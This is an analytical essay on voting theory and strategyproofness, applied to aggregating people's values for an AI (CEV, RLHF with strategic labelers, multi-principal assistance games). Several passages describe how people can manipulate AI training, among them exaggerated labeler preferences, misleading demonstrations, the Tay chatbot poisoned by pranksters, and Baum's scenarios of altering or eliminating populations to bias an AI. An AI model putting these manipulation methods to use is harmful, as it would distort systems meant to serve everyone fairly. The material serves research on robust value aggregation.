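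They also claim that if ε is below 1/(nk³), where n is the number of voters, only mixtures of unilateral and duple rules are possible. This can't be exactly right, because a rule that uses plurality with probability ε and the random ballot otherwise never rewards a lie by more than ε, yet is not such a mixture. Their proof also assumes that each voter's utilities are evenly spaced. *Voting with Coarse Beliefs* (Leung, Lui and Pass, 2014) later describes the result as applying only when ε is much smaller than 1/n². Rules with a very small ε may still have to be close to Gibbard's mixtures, as the plurality example is.

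### What the small bound leaves out

If one ballot hardly matters, a voter also gains almost nothing by voting honestly. In the enlarged example, a copy of participant 1 who votes honestly for S instead of their least favourite, F, gains only 0.00025. With a lead of 100,000 votes, they would gain practically nothing. A small bribe or a wish to please a friend could easily outweigh such small gains.

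*Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* (2010) offers a remedy, which it applies to pricing and to the location of facilities. The organizers usually run the noisy rule, but with a small probability they run another rule that makes lying costly. For a vote, the random ballot is the obvious choice of second rule. Suppose the designers use it 1% of the time with a million voters. A copy of participant 5 who names S instead of G then loses

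0.01 × 0.000001 × 0.5 = 0.000000005,

while the lie still gains them about 0.00006 through the noisy rule. The penalty is more than 10,000 times too small.

The bound also protects only against people who act alone. If 1,000 copies of participant 5 all name S, the probability of S rises from 0.5 to 0.62 and each of them gains about 0.06. In general, 1,000 people who coordinate can raise a probability by a factor of up to exp(1), or about 2.7, so the bound barely restricts them.

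The designers could reduce ε to a millionth, so that 1,000 people together could raise a probability by a factor of only 1.001. But in a vote among a million people, a lead of 100,000 would then have a weight of only exp(0.05), and the rule would be little better than picking a procedure by lot. In a vote among 8 billion people, a lead of 1%, or 80 million votes, would have a weight of exp(40). So a worldwide consultation could resist groups of 1,000, although binding pacts among millions would still be a problem.

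Whether 0.1% is small also depends on the stakes. If a participant's worst outcome is the end of everything they care about, a gain of 0.1% is like avoiding a one-in-a-thousand chance of that outcome, and people go to considerable trouble to avoid risks of that size.

### Honesty as the best reply on average

The rules so far limit what a liar can gain, even one who knows every other ballot. Real participants would know much less. Leung and colleagues describe a voter who thinks everyone else will vote for option A with the same probability, somewhere between 0.49 and 0.53. If every value in that range seems equally likely, the chance of an exact tie among a million voters is about 25 in a million. Even under plain plurality, this voter would expect to gain very little by lying.

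Economists call a rule Bayesian incentive compatible if honesty gives each participant the highest expected utility, given their beliefs about the others and assuming the others are honest. *Ordinally Bayesian Incentive Compatible Voting Rules* (Majumdar and Sen, 2004) studies a strict version for rules that don't use chance, in which honesty must be best on every utility scale that fits the participant's ranking. If participants think all rankings are equally likely, many rules meet this standard. Semin Kim finds that when the options look alike beforehand, honesty is the best strategy on average under essentially any efficient rule based on rankings.

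But for almost any other beliefs in which people's rankings are independent of each other, Majumdar and Sen find that the only rules that pass and respect a unanimous first choice are dictatorships. A plurality vote with three people shows why. Participant 5 ranks the procedures G, S, F. If each of the other two is equally likely to name any procedure, a vote for G and a vote for S reduce F's chance by the same amount, so participant 5 should name G. Suppose instead that each of the others names S with probability 0.35, F with 0.33 and G with 0.32. F then has an 18.6% chance of winning if participant 5 votes for G, and 17.9% if they vote for S. Participant 5 should therefore name S instead of G if they value S at more than about 0.985, so plurality fails the strict test.

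In *Ordinally Bayesian incentive compatible probabilistic voting rules*, Majumdar and Roy (2021) find probabilistic rules for two voters with independent beliefs that treat both voters alike, satisfy ex post Pareto and pass the test without being random dictatorships. If the rule must also treat all options alike, random dictatorship is again the only possibility with three options, but not always with four or more.

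These results let the designers fit the rule to particular beliefs, but the designers may not know what participants believe. According to Leung and colleagues, McLennan proved in 2011 that the random ballot is the only rule that satisfies ex post Pareto, treats voters alike and makes honesty best for everyone who thinks the other ballots are independent draws from the same distribution, whatever that distribution is. Leung and colleagues add that if the rule is allowed a small chance of violating ex post Pareto, it must still be close to the random ballot.

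They avoid the problem by assuming that people's beliefs are coarse, for example that people think in whole percentages. Their rule adopts the plurality leader if its lead is larger than a threshold of about the square root of the number of voters. Otherwise it eliminates every option that trails the leader by more than the threshold and counts the ballots again. In the enlarged example the threshold is about 1,000 votes, so the rule eliminates G. The copies of participant 5 then count as supporters of S, so they have no reason to name S from the start.

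A lie can matter only if it changes which options the rule eliminates. People with coarse beliefs think this is extremely unlikely when there are many voters, so a tiny chance of using a rule that punishes lying is enough to make honesty best. For this result to hold, there must also be a minimum gap between a voter's utilities, like the one Dutta and colleagues assume. The designers would get honest ballots but not the compromise, because S wins the second count by 600,000 votes to 400,000.

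#### When people report how strongly they feel

Requiring only that honesty be each person's best choice on average doesn't solve the problem of exaggerated utilities. In *A General Impossibility Theorem on Pareto Efficiency and Bayesian Incentive Compatibility*, Kikuchi and Koriyama (2023) study rules that ask for utilities and may use chance. They prove that a Bayesian incentive compatible rule is dictatorial if no other rule would make somebody better off and nobody worse off, on average over everything people might turn out to want. This holds even with only two options and even if people's utilities are correlated, as long as every combination of utilities is possible.

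Their proof first shows that an efficient rule must give each person a fixed weight and choose the option with the highest weighted total of reported utilities. Unless one person has all the weight, somebody has a reason to report 1 for their favourite and 0 for their least favourite. Suppose Ann values S at 0.6 and G at 0.5, Ben values S at 0.3 and G at 0.7, and they have equal weights. If both report honestly, G wins by 1.2 to 0.9. If Ann instead reports 1 for S and 0 for G, S wins by 1.3 to 0.7, so Ann gains 0.1 and Ben loses 0.4.

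Majority voting between two procedures avoids this problem by ignoring how strongly people feel, which is also why it isn't efficient in Kikuchi and Koriyama's sense. They also mention a 2007 result by Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein, who showed that organizers can come close to efficiency by linking many similar, independent decisions and limiting how often each person can claim to feel strongly. A consultation that chooses one idealization procedure can't do this because it makes only one decision.

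### Honesty for only some utility scales

The random ballot gives people no reason to lie, even if they can hardly tell their first choice from their second. Designers may be willing to give up that guarantee for such people. In *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions*, Lederer (2025) asks which rules become possible if only people with certain utility scales must have no reason to lie.

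One of his rules adopts any procedure that more than half of the participants name. If no procedure has a majority, the rule picks one of the named procedures at random, each with equal probability. With three procedures, honesty is always best for people who value their second choice at no more than 0.5, on a scale where their favourite is 1 and their least favourite is 0. In the original example, participant 5 values S at exactly 0.5 and no longer gains by naming it, because getting S for certain is worth the same to them as an equal chance of each of the three.

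But participant 1 values G at 0.8. If two of the others name G and two name F, an honest vote for S gives each procedure a one-in-three chance, which is worth 0.6 to participant 1. Voting for G instead gives G a majority, which is worth 0.8. Longer menus make the condition stricter. With ten procedures, someone who values their eight lowest choices at 0 must value their second choice at no more than 1/9 to meet it.

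Another of Lederer's rules is the random ballot, except that it adopts a procedure for certain if all but k participants name it. With three procedures, honesty is then best for anyone who values their second choice at no more than 1/(k + 1). If the designers wanted to adopt any procedure that 90% of a million people named, k would be 100,000, and the rule would suit only people who consider their second choice almost worthless.

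It is harder still to guarantee that a majority winner is chosen. With three procedures, the designers can choose the majority winner if there is one and otherwise pick by lot, but honesty is always best only for people who value their second choice at exactly 0.5. People who value it less may gain by lying to create a cycle, as participant 1 could in the earlier example, and people who value it more may gain by lying so that their second choice wins outright instead of going to the lot. Lederer proves that with four or more procedures and five, seven, or at least nine voters, no rule can always choose the majority winner when there is one without sometimes giving someone a reason to lie. This holds even if everyone assigns the same value to their first choice, the same value to their second, and so on.

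That impossibility disappears under a weaker test from *Weak Strategyproofness in Randomized Social Choice* (Brandt and Lederer, 2024). The test counts a lie as successful only if it benefits the liar on every utility scale that fits their ranking. Plurality still fails, because participant 5's original lie benefits them whatever their exact utilities are. But choosing the majority winner, or picking at random if there is none, passes with any number of procedures. A lie could benefit the liar on every scale only if it made their favourite the majority winner or stopped their last choice from being one, and an honest ballot already does as much as possible towards both. This may not reassure the designers much, since participants know their own utilities and will lie if it benefits them on that one scale.

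### Strategic raters in AI training

AI developers already combine people's judgments in reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people called labelers compare pairs of responses and the developers train a model to produce the kind that labelers prefer. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens if labelers try to steer the result. In the paper's setup, each labeler weights every feature of a response, and the developers estimate these weights from the comparisons.

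Two existing methods designed for labelers who disagree can be manipulated. One maximizes the labelers' total welfare. Suppose Ann cares only about frankness and Ben only about kindness. The model can give response a, which scores ½ on both, or response b, which scores ¾ on frankness and 0 on kindness. If both labelers report honestly, a's total is 1 and b's is ¾, so the model gives a. If Ann pretends to dislike kindness as much as she likes frankness, a's total falls to ½ while b's stays at ¾, so the model gives b. This raises Ann's actual welfare from ½ to ¾ and lowers Ben's from ½ to 0.

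One liar can do far more damage than this. In another example, all the labelers but one want a response that is very good for them. The remaining labeler slightly prefers a different response, which is full of a feature nobody cares about. This labeler gets their preferred response by claiming to care enormously about that feature, and the group loses almost all of its welfare. These examples are constructed worst cases, so they don't show how often real labelers lie or how much harm their lies do.

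Kleine Buening and colleagues then use Gibbard's theorem to show that full strategyproofness can also greatly reduce welfare. With k labelers, a strategyproof method can't guarantee more than 1/k of the best achievable welfare. In the worst case, people again have different favourites but all like the same second choice almost as much.

Their alternative method estimates each labeler's weights, takes the median weight for each feature, and trains the model to do well on those medians even if the estimates are somewhat wrong. It assumes the model can raise or lower each feature independently. The best policy then pushes a feature as high as possible if its median weight is positive and as low as possible if the median is negative. If the weights are known perfectly, this amounts to a majority vote on each feature, and nobody can gain by lying.

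With a limited number of comparisons, errors in the estimates can let a labeler gain a little by lying. The bound on this gain shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons per labeler, so four times as many comparisons halve it. The bound also depends on whether the comparisons cover everything the model might do, because a lying labeler could steer the model toward any behavior.

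With d features, k labelers and n comparisons per labeler, the bound on lost welfare has one part proportional to √(d/k) and another proportional to k√(d/n). Adding labelers reduces the first part but increases the second. To keep the second part the same with 10 times as many labelers, each must make 100 times as many comparisons. With a million participants, it would be impossible in practice for each to make enough comparisons.

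The first part also relies on the median being close to the average when there are many labelers. This is reasonable if opinions are spread evenly around the average, but it fails if they are lopsided, however many labelers there are. Suppose 60% of people give a feature a weight of 1 and 40% give it −3. The median is 1, so the method raises the feature as far as it can. But the average is −0.6, so the group would be better off with as little of the feature as possible.

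A consultation on S, G and F couldn't use this method directly, because the designers can't adjust the features of three fixed procedures independently. But the examples show that if designers infer weights from people's answers and add them up, one person can gain a lot of influence by exaggerating.

### Maximal lotteries

Designers who think most people will be honest could choose the rule that best represents honest ballots, and accept that lying will sometimes help a voter. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, recommend maximal lotteries for training language models. They point out that standard training from human feedback in effect uses the Borda count, which can overrule a majority, as it did in Koray and Slinko's example with three voters.

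A lottery is maximal if, when we draw one option from it and one from any other lottery, on average at least as many people prefer the first option as prefer the second. If there is a majority winner, the maximal lottery gives it probability 1. In the five-person example, it picks G for certain, and none of the five can gain by lying.

When there is no majority winner, the lottery usually divides the probability among several procedures. Suppose two people rank the procedures S, F, G, four rank them F, G, S, and three rank them G, S, F. S beats F by 1 vote, F beats G by 3, and G beats S by 5. In a three-procedure cycle, each procedure's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so S gets 3/9, F 5/9 and G 1/9.

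Maura-Rivero and colleagues also value the fact that near-copies of an option don't distort the result. Designers couldn't help S by adding a second version of it to the menu, though they could under the random pair vote.

But the cycle gives people a reason to lie. If one of the three people who rank G first reports S, G, F instead, G beats S by only 3 votes, and the probabilities become 3/7 for S, 3/7 for F and 1/7 for G.

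| Ballots | G (liar's favourite) | S (second choice) | F (last choice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| After the lie | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.43 |

The lie makes the liar's first and second choices both more likely, so it raises their expected utility on every utility scale that fits their true ranking. Maximal lotteries therefore fail even Brandt and Lederer's weaker test.

In a large vote, a single lie like this has very little effect. With 100,000 copies of each of the nine people, it would reduce F's probability by about one in a million. One ballot can still change the lottery's probabilities sharply if it reverses the result of a very close contest. But with three procedures, a lie that does this moves probability from the procedure the liar prefers in that contest to the other one. One person can therefore gain much only if all three contests are close to a tie. However,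 if 100,000 of the 300,000 people who rank G first told the same lie, they would reduce F's probability from 56% to 43%, just as the one liar did among nine.

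## Inferring people's values instead of asking for ballots

Every voting rule so far starts from what participants choose to report. A defender of CEV could reply that CEV doesn't need reports. In Yudkowsky's essay, the AI works from knowledge about each person, which might include a complete readout of their brain state, and he says that coherence is not simply a matter of majority vote. An AI that knew participant 5 this well would detect both their preference for G over S and any plan to misreport it. Gibbard's theorem would then not constrain the designers, who could apply whatever rule makes the best use of people's true values. In the five-person example, they could get G for certain.

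Inferring people's values instead of asking for ballots leaves them no reason to mislead the AI if nothing they do can change what it concludes about them, or if it serves only one person. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes someone who sends messages about their preferences to an AI that aims to maximize that person's payoff. The honest message is always best, because a lie could only make the AI worse at helping them. But an AI that serves two people has to balance their preferences, and each person may want to shift that balance.

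### Behaviour as a ballot

Gibbard derived his 1973 result on voting from a more general theorem about game forms. Vlek's *Allan Gibbard* quotes him as saying that a game form "makes an outcome depend on individual actions of some specified sort". The action can be marking a ballot, but it can also be buying things, talking to a chatbot or spending a year in a monastery.

Gibbard (1978), in *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes*, extended the analysis to lotteries. A game form is straightforward if every player, whatever their utilities, has an action that is at least as good as any other, no matter what the other players do. Straightforward game forms are again mixtures of unilateral and duple ones, provided that each action is best for a range of similar utilities, not just one exact set.

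Suppose the AI watches the five participants for a month, infers each one's favourite procedure from how they handle their hard decisions, and adopts the most common favourite. Participant 5 normally talks problems over with friends. If they spend the month thinking alone instead, the AI will count them as a supporter of S, and their expected utility will rise from 0.25 to 0.5, just as it did when they lied on a plurality ballot.

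Better inference doesn't help as long as people's behaviour affects the result. Suppose each person had a best way to behave, whatever the others did. The designers could then write a table showing, for every set of utilities, how people would behave and what the AI would do in response. That table is a voting rule in which people report utilities, and it is strategyproof, because a false report would only replace a person's best behaviour with some other behaviour. If there are at least three procedures and the rule respects a unanimous favourite, it is a random dictatorship by Hylland's theorem. This argument assumes that people care only about the result, not the behaviour itself.

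People already adjust their behaviour to influence systems that learn from it. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports an online experiment showing that users may change what they engage with to steer later recommendations. For example, someone might skip a song they enjoy to avoid a stream of similar ones. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) describes TikTok users who followed accounts and shared content partly to change other people's feeds, so that the platform would not suppress marginalized groups.

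Distorted behaviour isn't always harmful. In the model from *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025), nobody is left worse off when users distort their ratings to promote content. But each user in that model gets their own recommendations, whereas a consultation on idealization produces one result for everybody.

Keeping the inference method secret might help prevent manipulation. *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (2025) notes that people are more likely to anticipate how an algorithm will use their data as algorithms become more transparent. But *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) argues that designers often can't guarantee that people won't know the method, just as they often can't keep a computer secure by hiding how it works. Secrecy would also be hard to justify to the people whose values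 the AI is supposed to serve.

### Several people teaching one robot

*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang et al., 2020) appears to be the first AI paper to apply Gibbard's theorem to inferred values. In an ordinary assistance game, a robot acts for one person and is initially unsure what they want. In a multi-principal game, it acts for several people, who may want different things. Each person first demonstrates a task, and the robot then infers their values and tries to maximize a measure of everyone's welfare, such as the total.

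A person's utility in this model is

α × (value of their own demonstration) + (1 − α) × (value of what the robot does).

The paper states two theorems based on Gibbard's. If α is small enough, a straightforward method that doesn't use chance must either let one person choose or limit the robot to two possible courses of action. If the method does use chance, it must be a mixture of unilateral and duple methods.

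To show what manipulation might look like, the researchers simulated two people and a robot on a 5 × 6 grid whose squares had three kinds of feature. Each walk lasted 40 steps. The robot pooled both people's walks, inferred one set of values, and used it to plan its own walk. Person 2 gave the three features weights of 0.9, 1 and 0. Person 2 did best by walking honestly when person 1 cared only about the first feature, but when person 1 cared only about the third, the researchers' program found a misleading walk that served person 2 better.

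Person 2 can exaggerate, as Ann and Ben did on the scale from 0 to 10. This robot tries to match the average number of times each feature appears in the two walks, so person 2 can raise the average by encountering a feature more often than they want to.

*Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, a second paper from the same year (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020), proves that a computer can find the best misleading demonstration against such a robot in polynomial time, so the difficulty of the calculation is little protection. However, the program is given the other people's demonstrations. The necessary exaggeration also grows with the number of people. To move the average by 5 encounters, one person among two must add 10, but one person among a million must add 5 million, which is impossible in a walk of 40 steps. In a large consultation, groups would therefore be a greater danger than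 individuals.

The researchers' real example is Tay, a chatbot Microsoft released in 2016 that learned from conversations on Twitter. Within 24 hours, a group of pranksters had taught it to make racist remarks by sending it many extreme messages.

### Making people live with their demonstrations

Fickinger and colleagues avoid the theorem by dropping the assumption that people care only about the final result. If a demonstration is real work that benefits the person doing it, that person loses some of that benefit by giving a misleading one. They call a method collegial if people earn a large enough share of their reward through their own actions.

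Let β be the weight a person puts on their own demonstration, compared with a weight of 1 on what the robot does. Honesty is then best if

β × (smallest loss from a misleading demonstration) > largest gain from misleading the robot.

The second paper gives two bounds on β. If rewards are whole numbers from 0 to M, every method is straightforward when β is above M. If rewards can be fractions, β must be above M/γ, where γ is the smallest gap between someone's best reward and a lower one. The paper doesn't include proofs, and the bounds seem to hold only for tasks with a single step. M limits the reward for one step, so a robot that works for T steps could give someone a reward of up to T × M, while they might lose only β from one dishonest step. With whole-number rewards, β would then have to be above T × M. People with several equally good demonstrations could still choose between them strategically.

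A lower β can help too. Suppose three people use plurality voting with three options, and one of them values the options at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. If one of the others votes for this person's second choice and the other votes for the third, an honest vote creates a three-way tie, worth 0.33, while a vote for the second choice makes it win outright, worth 0.4. Now suppose that voters also receive whatever they vote for, and that this matters as much to them as the group's result (β = 1). The honest vote is then worth 0.5 + 0.33 = 0.83, and the dishonest one is worth 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. Over all utilities that add up to 1, the share for which a voter might lie falls from 1/3 to 1/9.

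In the grid simulation, person 2 became honest only when β was above 100. (The program weighed reward against a squared distance between feature counts, so this doesn't mean that the walk had to matter 100 times as much as the robot's work.)

Fickinger and colleagues suggest that Tay would have avoided its trouble if it had learned from people's work accounts, where profanity has consequences. But people also hide sincere opinions at work. The method works only if it penalizes lies and not honest but unpopular views.

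### Trying out an idealization procedure

The first paper works out how long the learning phase must last. People take turns choosing among options, and each choice gives them a reward that the robot can't see. The robot then identifies each person's most frequent choice and adopts the option that is most people's favourite.

To disguise their favourite, a person has to choose something else at least half the time. If they have T turns and their favourite is worth Δ more than their second choice, the disguise costs at least (T/2) × Δ. If the robot then acts once, the most they can gain is the value C of their favourite. Lying therefore can't pay if

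T > 2C/Δ.

Participant 1 values S at 1 and G at 0.8, so Δ is 0.2 and more than 10 turns are enough. But if the robot's choice stays in force for K turns, the possible gain is K times as large, and participant 1 needs more than 10K turns. In a five-person plurality vote, participant 1 could gain at most 0.4 per turn, but they would still need more than 4K turns. To guarantee honesty in this way for an AI that will follow one procedure for 1,000 years, the designers would have to let participant 1 try out procedures for more than 4,000 years first.

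An irreversible choice of procedure therefore can't meet the condition. Also, participants value S, G and F for what the AI would eventually do to the world, which nobody can experience in a trial unless the AI already acts on everybody. Someone who cares about the distant future of a religion, for example, would get almost none of their reward during the learning phase.

The designers could instead let people choose procedures for their personal assistants and treat those choices as evidence. Someone who pretended to favour S would have to put up with an assistant that followed S. This would work better combined with the noisy voting rule described earlier, under which nobody among a million people could gain more than about 0.001 by lying. A person whose top two procedures differ by 0.2 would lose 0.1 × β by disguising their favourite half the time, where β is how much the assistant matters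 to them relative to the AI's eventual choice. Honesty is therefore best for them if β is above 0.01. Even that is a lot to expect if the eventual choice decides the future of humanity, and people nearly indifferent between their top two procedures would need a higher β. People may also honestly want one procedure for their own assistant and another for the world.

### What honest behaviour leaves out

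Honest choices, like first choices on a ballot, don't show how much people like a compromise. Fickinger and colleagues therefore propose a method that makes people reveal more. Each person chooses repeatedly, but gets a reward only for options they haven't chosen before. People who prefer to have good things sooner will choose their favourite first, then their second choice, and so on. An option earns 1 point each time it is somebody's first choice, 1/2 point for second place and 1/3 for third. Half the time the robot picks an option at random, and otherwise it picks one with probability proportional to its points. In the five-person example, S gets a probability of 34%, and G and F get 33% each, which is almost the same as picking at random all the time. The points have the same effect as drawing a person and then a place on their list by fixed odds, so the final choice is again one of Gibbard's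 mixtures.

Alanqary, Baba and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Recommend in Unknown Games*, find similar limits on what can be learned from behaviour. In their model, a moderator recommends actions to people and watches whether they comply. If people always do what is best for them, the moderator can only narrow their utilities down to a set of possibilities. If people sometimes make mistakes, but make worse mistakes less often, the moderator can learn their utilities except for the zero point and the unit of measurement. Without a common unit, the AI still can't tell whether participant 1 cares more than participant 3.

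### Changing values before the AI reads them

Reading people's brains would detect lies about their values, but people can also change what they value and how strongly. Because CEV gives strong wishes more weight than weak ones, a movement could try to gain influence over it by making its members more fervent. Extrapolation might undo this if the members would regret their fervour on reflection, but some would not.

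In *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, Baum (2024) surveys ways to change society's values before an AI measures them. Baum imagines two countries. One builds a powerful AI that follows the combined values of everyone alive, and the other invests in weapons. The second country then kills everyone in the first, and the AI follows the values of the survivors. Less violent methods include forced assimilation, policies that raise or lower the birth rate of particular groups, and copying AI systems in large numbers if they count as members of society.

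Strategyproof rules don't protect against such methods, because they only remove the reward for misreporting. In the five-person example, participant 1's expected utility under the random ballot is 0.56. If participants 3 and 4 were dead, S would have a 2/3 chance and G a 1/3 chance, raising participant 1's expected utility to 0.93.

Baum argues from historical cases such as genocide and voter suppression, and does not estimate how likely anyone is to do the same to influence an AI. The motive would be strongest if the AI were very powerful. Arbital's proposal is to extrapolate only people who are still alive, partly because this is a simple cutoff, but this rule rewards killing people to exclude their values. The designers could remove much of the reward by counting everyone who was alive on some past date, if they had good enough records to extrapolate those who have died since.

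The organizers could use only records from before they announced the project, since nobody could have shaped those with the consultation in mind. They would then know far more about some people than about others, and would ignore anything people had learned since.

Extrapolation offers some protection against other kinds of influence. If propaganda works by spreading false beliefs, F would correct them. Baum accepts that CEV may avoid the manipulation of present values but expects it to face other kinds of manipulation. Some influence is welcome, since teaching ethics also changes people's values. Baum concludes that designers need a separate ethical standard to distinguish good influence from bad, and that they can't derive it from society's combined values, because those values depend on which influences the designers allow.

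Arbital suggests removing strategic thinking from the extrapolated people. In one version of CEV, the extrapolated values of the project's contributors can veto the result for humanity as a whole. The AI deletes any worry an extrapolated person has about this veto and extrapolates them without it. This might stop idealized people from tailoring their wishes to avoid a veto, but it relies on the AI to distinguish strategy from sincere concern. Conitzer and colleagues ask whether someone could abuse the power to correct people's input by removing inconvenient feedback. If participant 5 sincerely came to prefer S, but the AI treated this as a trick, there would be no ballot recording the preference.

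### Choosing how the AI infers

Even perfect knowledge of people's rankings doesn't determine a choice. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters:

| Number of voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

The Borda count selects C, with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. Ranked pairs ignores the narrowest majority in the cycle, A's over B, and selects B. An AI that read all 23 minds without error would still need somebody to tell it which method to use. Kevin Baum and Slavkovik observe in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that work on aligning AI with human values tends to rely, often implicitly, on some way of combining people's values.

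Seth Baum (2020) separates three decisions that designers must make in advance: whose values count, how to identify those values, and how to combine them. Designers can't make these decisions by consulting society's combined values, because nobody knows what those values are until they have made them.

With idealization, the second decision leads back to the original choice of procedures, since idealized people can't choose the procedure that first idealizes them. Most of the five might come to trust whichever procedure they had been through, whether years of solitary reflection or years of discussion.

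If the designers choose the inference method themselves, they avoid dishonest ballots, but they make the decision they had hoped to leave to others. If they ask people to choose from three or more methods, they need a voting rule, and Gibbard's theorem applies to that vote.

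## Deals between participants and hostile ballots

Under a strategyproof rule, no participant can gain by lying alone, but several may gain by lying together. In the five-person example, suppose the designers use the random ballot and all five participants agree to name G, so that G wins for certain. The table compares this agreement with honest voting and with the case where participant 1 breaks the agreement by naming S.

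| Participant | Honest ballots | Everyone names G | Participant 1 names S, the rest name G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

Everyone gains from the agreement, but participant 1 gains even more by breaking it. If only participant 1 does so, S has a 0.2 chance of winning and G a 0.8 chance, which is worth 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.84 to participant 1. Participants 2, 3 and 4 have the same incentive, and if all four break the agreement, each is back to 0.56.

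Strategyproofness makes the agreement fragile. An honest ballot is a participant's best choice whatever the others do, so anyone who has promised a dishonest one has a reason to break the promise. The agreement will hold only if something makes it binding, such as open ballots and a penalty for breaking it.

### Rules that make a compromise stable

A voting rule can also remove the temptation. *Some chance for consensus* (Heitzig and Simmons, 2010) proposes a rule in which each participant secretly submits two ballots, one naming a consensus option and the other a favourite. If all the consensus ballots name the same option, it wins. Otherwise the organizers draw one of the favourite ballots at random and adopt the option it names.

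Suppose all five participants name G on their consensus ballots. If participant 1 switches to S, the result is the random ballot's lottery, which is worth 0.56 to them, while G is worth 0.8. Nobody can gain by switching, so the participants don't need a contract.

Heitzig and Simmons prove that groups also have no reason to break such a consensus. They assume that at least one option is a potential consensus, meaning that nobody likes it less than the random ballot's lottery and somebody likes it more. No group would then want to leave an agreement exactly when it meets two conditions. It must settle on an option that nobody likes less than the lottery, or on a mixture of such options, and it must be impossible to make anyone better off without making someone else worse off. A group smaller than the whole electorate can only spoil the consensus and bring back the lottery, which none of its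 members prefers. The whole electorate has no reason to leave either, because it can't improve on the agreement.

Whether a group reaches a compromise can depend on its fallback, the rule it uses if talks fail. In one of their examples, six of ten people favour A, which is the status quo, four favour B, and everyone likes C almost as much as their favourite. If the fallback is the status quo or a majority vote, the six will block C and get A. If it is the random ballot, blocking C would leave them with a 40% risk of B, so they have a reason to accept C.

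The rule doesn't contradict Gibbard's results, because participants have no single best way to fill in the consensus ballot. If the menu had a second compromise as good as G, each participant would want to name whichever one the others were naming. They also need to talk beforehand, because if their consensus ballots are scattered among several options, no one person can create a consensus by switching.

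A second version of the rule draws a proposal at random and adopts it if nobody rates it below the lottery. Participants then have no reason to misreport their ratings, but they may misreport their favourites to make the lottery look worse to somebody else, as participant 1 did earlier by pretending to favour F.

#### When not everyone will agree

In a consultation with a million participants, somebody will almost certainly withhold consent. Heitzig, Simmons and Constantino (2024), in *Fair group decisions via non-deterministic proportional consensus*, offer a rule for such cases called MaxParC (maximal partial consensus). Participants rate each procedure from 0 to 100. A rating of 21 means the participant will approve the procedure if fewer than 21% of participants don't approve it. The organizers work out who approves each procedure, then draw one ballot at random. Of the procedures that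 participant approves, they adopt the one with the most approval overall.

Suppose everyone rates their favourite at 100, and participants 1 to 4 rate G at 1, so they approve it only if everyone else does. All five then approve G, and it wins whichever ballot the organizers draw. If participant 1 lowers their rating of G to 0, participants 2, 3 and 4 stop approving it too, and the outcome is again the random ballot's lottery.

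Now suppose that participant 2 values G at only 0.45 and won't approve it. If participants 1, 3 and 4 rate G at 21, they will still approve it, because only 20% are against. G then has a 0.8 chance and S has 0.2. This is worth 0.56 to participant 2, compared with 0.49 under the random ballot, and the other four do better too. But when the others' ratings allow for one dissenter, a participant can gain by being that dissenter. If participant 2 valued G at 0.8 like the others, refusing to approve it would raise their expected utility from 0.8 to 0.84.

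The same researchers also study the Nash Lottery, which chooses the probabilities that maximize the product of everyone's expected ratings. If everyone rates honestly, it always picks G in the five-person example. But finding the probabilities requires a computer, and raising the rating of one option can increase another's chance of winning.

Heitzig and colleagues tested these rules in almost 3 million simulated decisions. Average satisfaction, on a scale from each voter's least favourite option (0%) to their favourite (100%), was about 67% under plurality, 61% under MaxParC and 57% under the random ballot. They also ran an online experiment in which 616 people voted in groups of five on how to divide money. After eight rounds with each rule, 32% chose MaxParC over plurality for the final rounds. People who were more often in the majority were more likely to choose plurality.

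Heitzig and Simmons (2020), in *Efficient democratic decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus*, recommend nondeterministic voting rules for decisions that a group makes often and that are not momentous. They observe that few people would flip a coin to decide which of two newlyweds should be the household's dictator. Consulting people on how an AI should idealize their values is closer to that decision than to the couple's everyday ones.

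### Bargaining with a lottery in the background

If participants can make binding deals, the random ballot is what they get when bargaining fails. Participants 3 and 4 would accept any deal worth at least 0.56 to them, so participants 1 and 2 could hold out for a lottery that gives G a 70% chance and S a 30% chance. That lottery is worth 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 to participants 3 and 4, and 0.86 to participants 1 and 2. Participants 3 and 4 could likewise demand a lottery with F in place of S.

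The philosopher Nick Bostrom used a lottery in this way in *Moral uncertainty* (2009) to help a person who is unsure which moral theory is right. The person imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain and then vote, believing that each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. In fact, the option with the most votes always wins. The delegates' belief in the lottery gives even a majority a reason to bargain, but an unpopular option can't win by luck because nobody runs the lottery.

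Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, give the example of Kira, who must choose between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She gives 40% probability to a theory that counts only human welfare, 30% to one that also counts vertebrates, 10% to one that counts all animals, and 20% to one that forbids pork. The most probable theory favours the pie, but Newberry and Ord think her parliament would most plausibly settle on the curry, since no delegate would strongly object to it.

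Newberry and Ord admit that the delegates in a real parliament would see through the deception. Kira's delegates are imaginary, so she can assume that they don't, and Newberry and Ord suggest that she could also assume away their incentives to misreport their preferences. Designers can't make these assumptions about real participants. Once a majority knew that the most votes would win, it would have no need to bargain.

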